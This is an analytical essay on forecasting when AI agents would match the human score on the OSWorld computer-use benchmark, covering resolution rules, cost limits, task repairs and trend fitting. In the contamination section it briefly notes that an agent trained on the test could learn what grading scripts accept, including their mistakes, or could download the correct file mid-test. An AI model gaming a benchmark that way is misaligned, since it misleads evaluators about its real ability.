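A better objection is that Agent S3 can make ten attempts, each on a fresh computer, and discard nine, which the students could not do. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that parallel attempts could interfere with one another on a user's own desktop, or when they share an email account or a shopping cart. AI Digest's rule also required "realistic deployment constraints", and a strict judge could have rejected the 72.6% on that ground.

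### Cost and contamination

The case for counting the 72.6% score is weaker under AI Digest's cost limit, which allowed a system to spend no more on computing than a person would be paid to do the same task equally well. One attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost $7.20, and describing and judging them added at least $0.14. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, $7.34 pays for 22 minutes of work. The students' median time was under two minutes, and their average, even with the long tasks, was probably well below 22. These prices are for GPT-5, but the December system made half its attempts with Claude Opus 4.5, so its cost may have been different.

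AI Digest accepted the 72.6% result. If it had excluded that result for its cost, the best remaining score on the verified list for 2025 might have been 67.1%, from a UiPath framework that made one attempt per task. In that case, no AI score would have reached the human score that year. The traders hardly discussed cost, although one noticed that no cost had been reported for an earlier framework, CoACT-1, and assumed that it qualified anyway.

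AI Digest reserved the right to adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that contaminated training, in which a system learns the test itself, had substantially raised it. This clause is hard to apply to AGI-0. AGI, Inc. says it trained the agent on hundreds of thousands of tasks and used task-specific checkers to decide which attempts to reward. The company's phrase "OSWorld tasks" could mean the benchmark's own tasks or new tasks in the same virtual machines. If training included the benchmark's own tasks and scripts, the agent could have learned what each script accepts, including its mistakes. So there is evidence of possible contamination but no measure of how much it raised the score, and the clause required both. Testing the agent on new tasks of the same kind would help show whether its score depends on having learned the benchmark.

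OSWorld's tasks and reference files are public, so a model could be trained on them by accident. Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination as medium and notes that an agent could even download the correct file during a test, though it knows of no case where this has happened. A rule that disqualified every model that might have seen the tasks would exclude almost all of them.

### How the tasks changed under the forecasts

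AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when only the original OSWorld tasks existed. By the end of 2025, the published scores were for OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of those tasks.

Some of the repairs made tasks easier to pass. One task asks the agent to join two data files but doesn't explain what to do with the second header row, and the script now accepts any sensible treatment. Some document checks give partial points instead of all or nothing, which may be why AGI, Inc. reported a score that includes a fraction of a task. Other repairs closed off shortcuts. For example, some instructions now limit the agent to an image editor's built-in features.

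Some scores rose on the repaired tasks and others fell, as one Manifold trader pointed out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original tasks and about 36% on the repaired ones. OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 36% to about 31% with a limit of 100 steps, and from 32.6% to about 31% with a limit of 50. Part of the fall may be because OpenAI reported the original scores itself, whereas XLANG Lab tested the repaired tasks with its own version of the agent, built partly from public examples.

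We can't infer from these shifts what Agent S3 would have scored on the original tasks. They range from a loss of about five points to a gain of nearly ten, and Agent S3 beat the human score by a quarter of a point.

The repairs also affect the human score, since the students took the original tasks and nobody has published a new human score on the repaired ones. As an invented example, if the repairs fixed 18 tasks that no student could have passed, and the students would have passed three quarters of them once repaired, the human score would rise to 76.0%. That is higher than both Agent S3's 72.6% and GPT-5.4's 75.0%, so the crossing date for verified results would move to 17 April 2026, when a framework called OpenAPA scored 78.3%.

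The tasks kept changing after July 2025, partly because XLANG Lab made later edits and partly because about 10% of them, or about 36 tasks, depend on live websites. One asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend, and its script looks for items at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Even one such change could matter, because the December result depended on a single task.

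### How the 2025 question was resolved

AI Digest's rule referred only to "OSWorld" and did not cover changes to the benchmark. After the repaired version came out, a trader on Manifold asked Eli Lifland, one of the survey's authors, whether its scores should count, and argued that they should not because they weren't comparable with earlier ones. Lifland was initially inclined to agree. He planned to ask XLANG Lab for a score on the original tasks and, if there was none, to estimate one or cancel the question.

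Keeping to the original benchmark would have matched what the forecasters thought they were predicting. But the trader doubted that anyone would run the old tasks again, and the official leaderboard had already switched to verified results by default, so someone would probably have had to settle the question by guessing.

By the end of the year, the traders were treating OSWorld-Verified as the benchmark that counted, but they still disagreed about which systems were eligible. One had thought the question covered only single models and later admitted to misreading the criteria, which allowed any AI system. Another hadn't noticed that the leaderboard's default view left out agent frameworks, which had the highest scores.

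The official result also changed. Epoch AI's analysis of the survey, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, originally gave the best score of 2025 as 66.3%, but a later note changed this to 72.6% without explanation. The old figure was probably Claude Opus 4.5's score on its own, because Wizwand lists that model at exactly 66.3%. Even if AI Digest's criteria allowed only one attempt, 66.3% was too low, because they allowed frameworks and UiPath's had scored 67.1% in a single attempt.

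The correction moved the result from the 60–70% range to 70–80%, and Manifold's market, where traders had bet on ranges, resolved to 70–80% on 17 January 2026. The correction also moved the result from below the human score to just above it. A forecast that AI would pass the human score in 2025 therefore became right instead of wrong, though no AI system had changed.

### A model resolution rule

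A rule written in advance could have settled most of these disputes. One version, for a question that asks what AI can do by any method, would be:

The forecast is for the first date on which an AI system scores at least 72.36% on OSWorld-Verified. The tester must use the version of the tasks current on the day of the test, but may leave out the eight Google Drive tasks. XLANG Lab must have verified the result, and the date that counts is the one on its list. Single models and agent frameworks both count, whether or not the public can use them. A system may attempt a task several times, but it must choose one attempt without help from the scoring script or the reference answers. If the list gives several runs of the same system, their average counts. There is no cost limit. A result does not count if the developer or XLANG Lab has said that the system was trained on the benchmark's test tasks.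 If XLANG Lab stops verifying results or replaces the benchmark, a judge named in advance decides from published scores on the last verified version. The judge may correct errors for 60 days after announcing the answer, after which the answer is final.

Under this rule, the crossing date is 11 December 2025. The threshold stays at 72.36% even if people score higher on the repaired tasks in a later study, because forecasters need a fixed target. The rule allows the tasks to change somewhat, because freezing them would leave broken websites in the test. An employer comparing AI with paid staff should add a cost limit and require a single attempt on an ordinary computer, and should expect a later date.

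## Estimating a date from past scores

Once the threshold and the resolution rule are fixed, a forecaster can plot the best scores so far, fit a curve to them and see when the curve reaches the 72.36% threshold. The date depends on the shape of the curve, which scores are included and how high scores can go. For OSWorld, fits that a forecaster could have made in the first half of 2025 give dates from April 2025 to July 2027.

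### Straight lines and S-curves

The simplest method assumes that the best score gains the same number of points every month. If it was p₁ at time t₁ and p₂ at time t₂, the straight line reaches the human score h at

t = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × (h − p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)

OSWorld's best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% in December 2024, or about 1.53 points a month. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 47.86 points and match the human score of 72.36% in another 31 months, around July 2027.

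But a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, and this straight line is below 0% before August 2023 and above 100% after January 2029. Between those dates, the score is also unlikely to rise by the same number of points each year. When a benchmark is new, most tasks are far too hard, so a better model completes only a few more. Later, many tasks come within reach at once and the score climbs quickly. Near the end, only the hardest or faulty tasks remain and the score climbs slowly again, which makes the curve S-shaped.

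The usual way to fit one is to convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

ℓ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds run from minus infinity at 0% to plus infinity at 100%. A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in percentages, called a logistic curve or sigmoid. The formula for the date is the same as before, with ℓ in place of the raw score:

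t = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × (ℓ(h) − ℓ(p₂)) / (ℓ(p₂) − ℓ(p₁))

The same two OSWorld scores have log-odds of −1.970 and −1.125, and the human score has log-odds of 0.962. The log-odds rose by 0.844 in eight months, which means the odds of success doubled about every six and a half months. At that rate, the remaining 2.088 would take 19.8 months, so the S-curve reaches the human score around August 2026, 11 months before the straight line does.

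For a newer pair of scores, a forecaster could use OpenAI's agent Operator. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025) gives 42.9% on OSWorld for the version based on the o3 model, and OpenAI (2025) confirms that it was released on 23 May. The log-odds rose by 0.840 in the 159 days between the 24.5% score in mid-December and the 42.9% score on 23 May. At that rate, the remaining 1.248 to the human score would take 236 days, which puts the crossing in mid-January 2026.

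The mid-December date for the 24.5% score is a guess, based on it being the best score when AI Digest's survey was running. Using 30 November instead moves the estimate to early February 2026, and using 31 December moves it to late December 2025.

| Scores used | Curve | Ceiling | Estimated crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and December 2024 | Straight line | none | July 2027 |
| April and December 2024 | S-curve | 100% | August 2026 |
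| April and December 2024 | S-curve | 90% | October 2026 |
| December 2024 and May 2025 | Straight line | none | February 2026 |
| December 2024 and May 2025 | S-curve | 100% | January 2026 |
| December 2024 and May 2025 | S-curve | 90% | February 2026 |

The verified crossing date was 11 December 2025. The S-curve fitted to the 2024 scores predicted a date eight months too late, and the one fitted to the newer scores was off by about a month, also too late. The straight line fitted to the 2024 scores was 19 months too late. It predicted a best score of 42.9% for December 2025, but Operator had already reached that score in May.

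The shape of the curve matters much less for the newer pair, where the two curves give dates less than three weeks apart. An S-curve is nearly straight between about 25% and 75%, so a straight line works almost as well once scores are in that range. The choice of curve matters most when a benchmark is new, which is also when there is the least data to base it on.

### The choice of ceiling

The ordinary S-curve assumes that scores can eventually reach 100%. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible because of faults, scores will level off near 90%, and the formula needs a ceiling L:

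ℓ(p) = ln(p / (L − p))

With L at 90%, the human score is much closer to the top of the curve, so the curve is already flattening when it reaches that score. This moves the estimate from the 2024 scores a little over two months later, to October 2026, and the estimate from the newer scores a month later, to mid-February. With L at 80%, the 2024 scores would give March 2027. With L at 72%, the curve would never reach the human score.

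A forecaster can't estimate the ceiling from early scores, because curves with very different ceilings look almost identical at first. Even a longer series may not be enough. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve with a free ceiling, and a Gompertz curve (an S-curve whose slowdown is longer than its take-off) to the record scores on five older benchmarks, each with seven to ten points. Krakauer chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower values being better.

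| Benchmark | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Fitted ceiling of the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |

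An S-curve is clearly the best fit only on GPQA Diamond. A straight line fits better on the two mathematics benchmarks, and all three models fit MMLU almost equally well. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is impossible. These results suggest setting the ceiling by inspecting the tasks instead of estimating it from the curve. A straight line is still not a good long-range forecast, because scores must eventually level off.

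Choosing the ceiling by inspection can also go wrong. A ceiling of 90% looked sensible for OSWorld until July 2026, when the record on Yutori's list reached 90.2%. At that score, the formula with L at 90% requires the logarithm of a negative number, so the true ceiling must be somewhat higher. The mistake would have shifted the estimated date by a month or two for a threshold of 72.36%, but by far more for a threshold of 89%, because the curve is almost flat there.

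### Jumps at model releases

Scores rise in steps when somebody releases a new model or framework, so a fit through two points depends heavily on when they fall relative to those releases. On 23 January 2025, three days after the survey closed, OpenAI released the model behind the first version of Operator. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that combines GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning and is trained to use the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen. VentureBeat reports that it scored 38.1% on OSWorld.

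Adding that score produces two more pairs. From mid-December to 23 January, the record rose by 13.6 points in 39 days, and an S-curve through those two scores reaches 72.36% in April 2025. From January to May it rose by only 4.8 points, and an S-curve through that pair reaches 72.36% in June 2027. A forecaster who refitted the curve to the latest two scores at each release would have changed the predicted date from August 2026 to April 2025 and then to June 2027 within five months.

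Errors in the measured scores also affect the estimated date. OpenAI said its automatic grader understated the improvement in May, and VentureBeat reports that the true gain could have been closer to 20 points than to five. A 20-point gain would have meant a score of 58.1% in May, which would have moved the estimated crossing from January 2026 to the beginning of August 2025. The date of a record can also be wrong. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* put OSWorld scores in April 2025 about halfway to the survey's median forecast of 60%, which means roughly 42%. If the record was already that high in mid-April, the S-curve from December reaches the human score in October 2025.

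A longer series averages out some of the jumps, but extrapolating from it assumes that jumps will keep coming. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes this point about AI capability in general. It models capability as a base component plus a reasoning component, and finds that S-shaped growth fits past data better than exponential growth. In that model, future progress depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. The paper tests the curves on the same data used to fit them, and that data covers few AI models, so the result is weak evidence for an imminent slowdown. I take it as a reason to doubt any fit that spans a single new technique, such as the fit to OSWorld scores from December 2024 to January 2025.

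### From a fitted curve to a range of dates

With more than two scores, the fitted line no longer passes through every point, and the scatter around it gives a rough measure of uncertainty. For example, an ordinary least-squares line fitted to the log-odds of the four OSWorld scores from April 2024 to May 2025 rises by 0.130 a month and reaches the human score in late February 2026.

The points lie about 0.24 from the line in log-odds, or around six percentage points near the middle of the scale. The slope has a standard error of 0.025, and its 80% range is wide, from 0.084 to 0.177 a month, because the fit estimates two parameters from only four points. The uncertainty in the whole line gives an 80% range for the date of roughly October 2025 to November 2026, which includes the actual date.

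The range extends four months before the central estimate and almost nine months after it. It is lopsided because the waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the rate of progress. If progress is a third slower than expected, the wait is 50% longer, but if it is a third faster, the wait is only 25% shorter. A symmetric range such as "February 2026, give or take six months" therefore misdescribes the fit.

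Another way to get a range is the bootstrap. The forecaster draws a new set of points at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, then refits the curve and notes the crossing date. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 80% of those dates is the 80% range. This works badly with very few points. Four scores can produce only 35 different sets, and four of those are one score repeated, which is not enough to fit a line.

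Both methods measure only the scatter of scores around an assumed curve, not the chance that the curve has the wrong shape or that the pace will change. A forecaster can easily account for uncertainty about the ceiling by running the fit under several ceilings and weighting the results. Using a 90% ceiling moves the four-score estimate from late February to mid-April 2026, so a forecaster who thought the two ceilings equally likely would weight the two distributions of dates equally. No comparable formula exists for a change of pace, so the forecaster should widen the range by judgment, mostly on the late side, and leave some probability that AI never matches the human score.

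### Borrowing from other benchmarks

Four OSWorld scores are weak evidence for a trend, but the same models have scores on dozens of other tests. If general capability has risen steadily, a forecaster can estimate its trend from all the scores and use the OSWorld scores only to estimate how computer-use performance depends on general capability.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this two-step approach with direct fits. Their one-step method fits an S-curve from the release date, or from the computing power used in training, straight to the benchmark score. It uses only frontier models, those that no earlier (or smaller) model had beaten. The two-step method first fits a straight line from the date to a general measure of capability:

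z = c × date + d

It then fits an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score, where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a percentage:

score = σ(e × z + f)

The second step can use every model, strong or weak, if we assume that equally capable models get the same score. Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of capability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component of the benchmark scores, the single weighted combination that accounts for most of the differences between models.

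They tested all six combinations on 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each combination to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) on frontier models, in percentage points.

| General measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
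|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The second step cut the error by a quarter to a third when the forecast started from the date. For OSWorld, the four-score fit gains about 2.6 points a month as it passes the human score, so an error of 9.5 points corresponds to three to four months. Pimpale and colleagues warn that some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast made a year or more ahead would be.

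Their own forecasts for January 2026 now provide a longer test. They used the version with Elo ratings, since those were available for almost every leading model, and made separate forecasts for a simple agent set-up and for the best public frameworks. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best frameworks | Best score at the end of 2025 |
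|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. On RE-Bench, the method predicted that AI would pass the expert score around December 2026, about a year later than it did. The 95% range, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date, but at nearly eight years it was too wide to help anyone plan. All of the date ranges extended further after the central estimate than before it, as in the OSWorld example.

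Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too cautious, because almost all their data came from before models learned to spend more computing time on reasoning. For RE-Bench, whose scores can exceed 1, they chose a ceiling of 1.67, while Epoch AI gets 1.82 by averaging the estimated maximum for each task.

The difference between the two set-ups matters for computer use. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best frameworks to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 and the simple set-up to reach it in January 2028. A forecast fitted to the simple set-up could therefore be very inaccurate for a question that allows any framework, such as AI Digest's. They mention OSWorld only as a benchmark they hadn't covered.

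### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Chatbot ratings and a handful of academic tests measure skill at computer use only indirectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on a wider range of benchmarks, including OSWorld. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* explains that the organization introduced the index in October 2025 because leading models were scoring near the maximum on one benchmark after another, which made them hard to compare on any single benchmark.

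The method behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the score as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because models become able to do them at about the same level of capability, and shallow if the tasks range from easy to very hard. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope at once, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they did take.

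The capability of the best models turned out to rise in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), although the fit made no use of dates. That makes it easier to extrapolate than a score that bends at both ends. To turn it into a crossing date for OSWorld, a forecaster would solve the equation for the capability that produces the human score:

C = D + ℓ(h) / α = D + 0.962 / α

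and then find when the trend gets there. The slope has a large effect. Going from 24.5% to 72.36% takes 2.088 in log-odds, or 2.088/α units of capability. With an invented slope of 2.5, that would take 18 months at the average pace, and with a slope of 4 it would take 11. And the slope and difficulty are hardest to estimate for a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues note that when most models are still on the flat bottom of the curve, the fit tends to make the benchmark look harder than it is. OSWorld was in that position in April 2024.

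They forecast the index but not the two computer-use benchmarks in their data, OSWorld and OSUniverse. They say that the trend could be used for individual benchmarks, particularly those with few results, but that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better if the skills it tests differ from the general pattern. The fit predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, for example, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in pictures. Computer use needs both code and vision, so either kind of error could affect a forecast for it.

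Ho and colleagues also left out agent frameworks tuned to one benchmark, so a date estimated from the index would apply more to single models than to frameworks such as Agent S3.

As a test, the trend was fitted to data up to September 2024 and extended for a year, which gave a forecast that was slightly too low. That cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, was chosen to be as unfavourable as possible. A search for a change of pace in the full data found an increase from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in about April 2024. But the same search reported a change in 38% of simulated series that had none, so the apparent acceleration could be noise. A forecaster in late 2024 could not have known which pace to use, and the slower one would have given a wait about twice as long.

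The public version of the index uses a different scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, used it to make predictions about the end of 2026. The top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra forecast 169. A score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but Cotra lowered that forecast to 80% because progress would probably slow near the top. For benchmarks in the index where top scores were still far from the maximum, Cotra used the score that 169 implied without adjusting it. This procedure could have produced a forecast for OSWorld in 2024 if the index had existed then.

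### Extrapolation against judgment

The best argument for extrapolating from past scores is that it has worked before, in chess. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Chess was an easier case than OSWorld, though, because there were 30 years of data, the game didn't change, and the ratings have no ceiling.

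AI Digest's survey gives mixed evidence on whether judgment improves on extrapolating from past scores. On Cybench, some forecasters ignored the trend and argued from how hard the tasks looked, which Epoch AI thinks is one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach the top, and the median was seven points too high. On OSWorld, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, closer to the actual 72.6% than extrapolations from the two 2024 scores, which gave 43% with a straight line and 54% with an S-curve.

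One likely reason is that people knew things they could not have learned from two scores. Anthropic and OpenAI were starting to treat computer use as a product, and developers who train for a skill can raise its score much faster than general capability rises. The jump in January 2025 came from a model trained for computer use. Such training could also make the score a poor guide to computer use in general, but that is an objection to the benchmark more than to the forecast. Keeping the tasks secret might not have slowed the rise much. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of benchmark saturation, disputes the common belief that private test sets protect against it.

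Using only the best score introduces a bias, because the top result is partly luck. If 20 equally good systems each had one run, with Agent S3's standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 2.8 points above their true average, or roughly a month of progress on the four-score fit. A forecast of the record score should include this luck, so the trend is distorted only if the number of entrants changes. For OSWorld, that number probably grew as computer use became more popular.

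Changes to the tasks could shift the date by more. After the repairs of July 2025, some systems' scores fell by as much as five points and others rose by nearly ten. At the same pace of improvement, those changes would move the date between two months later and four months earlier. When Xie and colleagues released the repaired version, they advised testers on the benchmark's site to compare new results with other new results. A forecaster who follows that advice has to start a new series and loses most of the data.

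Some researchers put little trust in trend lines, even over short periods. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates how much room for improvement a benchmark has left, extends the trend in the average score by just 30 days. It gives that projection only 20% of the weight in its rating because the projection is so uncertain. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is more favourable, saying that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields and that agreement between independent trends should raise confidence. But it also says that the method assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

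I think extrapolation is most useful as a starting point, with forecasters explaining any departure from it. In January 2025, a forecaster starting from the extrapolated date of August 2026 could have chosen an earlier one because two large companies had begun to train models for computer use, which is a specific reason that others could check. Anyone who chose 2030 because the tasks looked hard would have had to explain why the odds of success would stop doubling every six or seven months.

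### Why OSWorld 2.0 has no usable trend yet

The same calculation for OSWorld 2.0 needs at least three dated scores from the same release of the tasks under the same conditions, and these don't exist yet. The highest full-completion score, Claude Opus 5's 44.33%, has no clear test date. The same model scored 31.43% in another run. Using the higher score would roughly double the estimated pace, because the gain in log-odds since the 20.6% at launch is 1.12 with the higher score and 0.57 with the lower one. The benchmark has only 108 workflows, so a score of 44% also has a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

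Epoch AI has begun to collect results that could eventually form a proper series. It charts full completion with a budget of 500 steps and records each run's reasoning setting, tools and estimated cost. A forecaster would still need the test dates, which release of the tasks each run used, and a human success rate to use as h.

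## Estimating a date from the length of tasks

A forecaster can also estimate a date from how long the tasks take people. Unlike fitting a curve to past scores, this method takes account of what the tasks involve, and it can use evidence from other kinds of work. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, developed it for software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. It reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025 METR applied the method to other domains, including computer use.

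A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

### The model

If a task takes a person t minutes and the AI's horizon is h minutes, the AI's probability p of completing the task follows from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

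When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. At that slope, an AI with a horizon of eight minutes would complete 50% of eight-minute tasks, 65% of four-minute tasks and 35% of 16-minute tasks.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises above 50%. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for Epoch AI, points out that going from 50% to 80% success multiplies the odds by four and, on METR's software tasks, divides the horizon by about four. With a slope of 0.6 it divides the horizon by five, so the same AI would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half.

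### From one score to a horizon

With results for each task, one can fit both the slope and the horizon. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed the slope and found the horizon at which the average predicted success matched the published score. METR cited both the assumed slope and the missing task-level data as reasons for caution about its OSWorld estimate.

The human times also needed correcting, because the students succeeded 72.36% of the time. At that rate, someone who restarted after every failure would need an average of 1/0.7236, or 1.38, attempts for each success. Dividing the students' median time of 111.94 seconds by 0.7236 gives a corrected median of about 155 seconds.

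We can illustrate this with the three difficulty groups from the students' test. Xie and colleagues put 28.72% of tasks in the shortest group (under a minute), 40.11% in the middle group (one to three minutes) and 30.17% in the longest. These shares add up to 99%, so we rescale them. We assume typical lengths of 0.5, 2 and 5 minutes, and the overall median of just under two minutes supports the middle one. If we divide each length by 0.7236 and use a slope of 0.6, Operator's 42.9% in May 2025 corresponds to a horizon of 1.7 minutes.

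METR itself estimated a time horizon of about two minutes for the best systems on both OSWorld and WebArena. METR (2026) says that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and mathematics, partly because of poor perception. But the horizons were growing at similar rates. If the rates are equal, computer use trails by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is about two years if horizons double every four months and three to four years if they double every seven.

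### The eight-minute forecast

In the summer of 2025, james oofou, a user of the online forum LessWrong, argued that METR's trend could have predicted AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another user asked for a prediction about something that hadn't happened yet, the best OSWorld score at the end of the year. The record at the time was about 45%.

The second user had already tried this estimate using actions instead of minutes. In a sample of 73 tasks, the task at the 45th percentile took about 27 actions. After two doublings by December, AI could complete tasks of about 100 actions, which would mean a score of about 80%. That seemed high to the user.

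In reply, james oofou estimated that the computer-use horizon was doubling every four months and would reach about eight minutes by the end of the year. Given the three difficulty groups, this suggested a score above 80%, depending on when companies released new models. Going from METR's two minutes to eight takes two doublings, or eight months, so the two-minute starting point must date from about the end of April. Starting from July would give only five minutes.

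The reply doesn't show how eight minutes becomes 80%. One way to get there is to count every task shorter than eight minutes as solved, which covers the first two groups and much of the third. But an AI with an eight-minute horizon fails half of the eight-minute tasks and some of the shorter ones. With a slope of 0.6 and the assumed lengths, before any correction for human failures, the prediction is lower:

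| Group | Share of tasks | Assumed length | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 28.72% | 0.5 minutes | 91.7% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 40.11% | 2 minutes | 76.9% |
| Over 3 minutes | 30.17% | 5 minutes | 60.0% |
| All | 99.00% | – | 76.0% |

The best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, about three points below this recalculation and at least seven below the original forecast. Ho's forecast of above 85% was further off.

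The 76% depends on the assumed task lengths, especially in the longest group, which includes tasks of 15 minutes or more. The next table shows how the result changes with different lengths. As a check, it also shows the score that the same lengths imply for a two-minute horizon in spring 2025.

| Assumed lengths in minutes | Score at a 2-minute horizon | Score at an 8-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
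| 0.5, 1.5 and 4 | 56% | 79% |
| 0.5, 2 and 5 | 52% | 76% |
| 0.5, 2 and 10 | 49% | 72% |
| 0.5, 2 and 5, each divided by 0.7236 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.5, 2 and 5, each divided by its group's human success rate | 46% | 70% |
| 0.75, 2.5 and 10 | 45% | 69% |
| Actual best score | 42.9% (May 2025) | 72.6% (December 2025) |

The uncorrected task lengths behind the 76% forecast fail this check, because they imply a starting score of 52% when the record was in the low forties. The rows that come close to the actual starting score predict 69% to 71%, so checking the starting point would have made the forecast a few points too low instead of a few points too high. Either error is small for a method that needs only a horizon, a doubling time and a rough idea of the task lengths.

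### From a horizon to a crossing date

With the corrected lengths, a score of 72.36% corresponds to a horizon of 8.7 minutes. The horizon was 1.7 minutes on 23 May 2025, so it must double 2.35 times to reach that level, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes. METR re-estimated its software trend in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170, and the table includes three doubling times from that update. These doubling times were not available in May 2025, so the dates based on them show how sensitive the method is and are not forecasts.

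| Doubling time | Source | Estimated crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Software, 2019 onwards | Late August 2026 |
| 131 days | Software, 2023 onwards | Late March 2026 |
| About 122 days | The LessWrong forecast | Early March 2026 |
| 89 days | Software, 2024 onwards | Mid-December 2025 |

The date in the last row is within about a week of the verified crossing on 11 December 2025, but nobody could have known in advance that the fastest software trend was the right one to use. The software trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the new set of tasks, compared with 165 days with the old set. Switching to the new set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

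The date also depends on the assumed slope. At four months per doubling, a slope of 0.9 puts the crossing in late December 2025 and a slope of 0.4 puts it at the end of June 2026, because with a shallower slope the horizon has to grow further for the same gain in score. The original OSWorld results give a rough check on the slope. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4V completed 16.78% of the shortest tasks, 13.12% of the middle group and 4.59% of the longest. With the assumed task lengths, the average slope is 0.43, though most of the fall comes between the middle group and the longest.

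The slope matters much less if the doubling time comes from OSWorld's own scores, and the method is then nearly the same as the S-curve in the previous section. If every task had the same length, each doubling of the horizon would add 0.6 to the log-odds of the score, so steady doubling would produce a straight line in log-odds. With OSWorld's mix of lengths, each doubling adds about 0.53, so the four-score fit's rise of 0.130 a month is equivalent to a doubling about every four months. The S-curve and a four-month doubling time taken from OSWorld are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence. The horizon adds information when the doubling time comes from other domains, or when the forecast is for a benchmark with longer tasks.

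### Why length is a weak guide to difficulty

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent using GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing that a task takes two hours would therefore be little help in predicting whether GPT-5 could do it.

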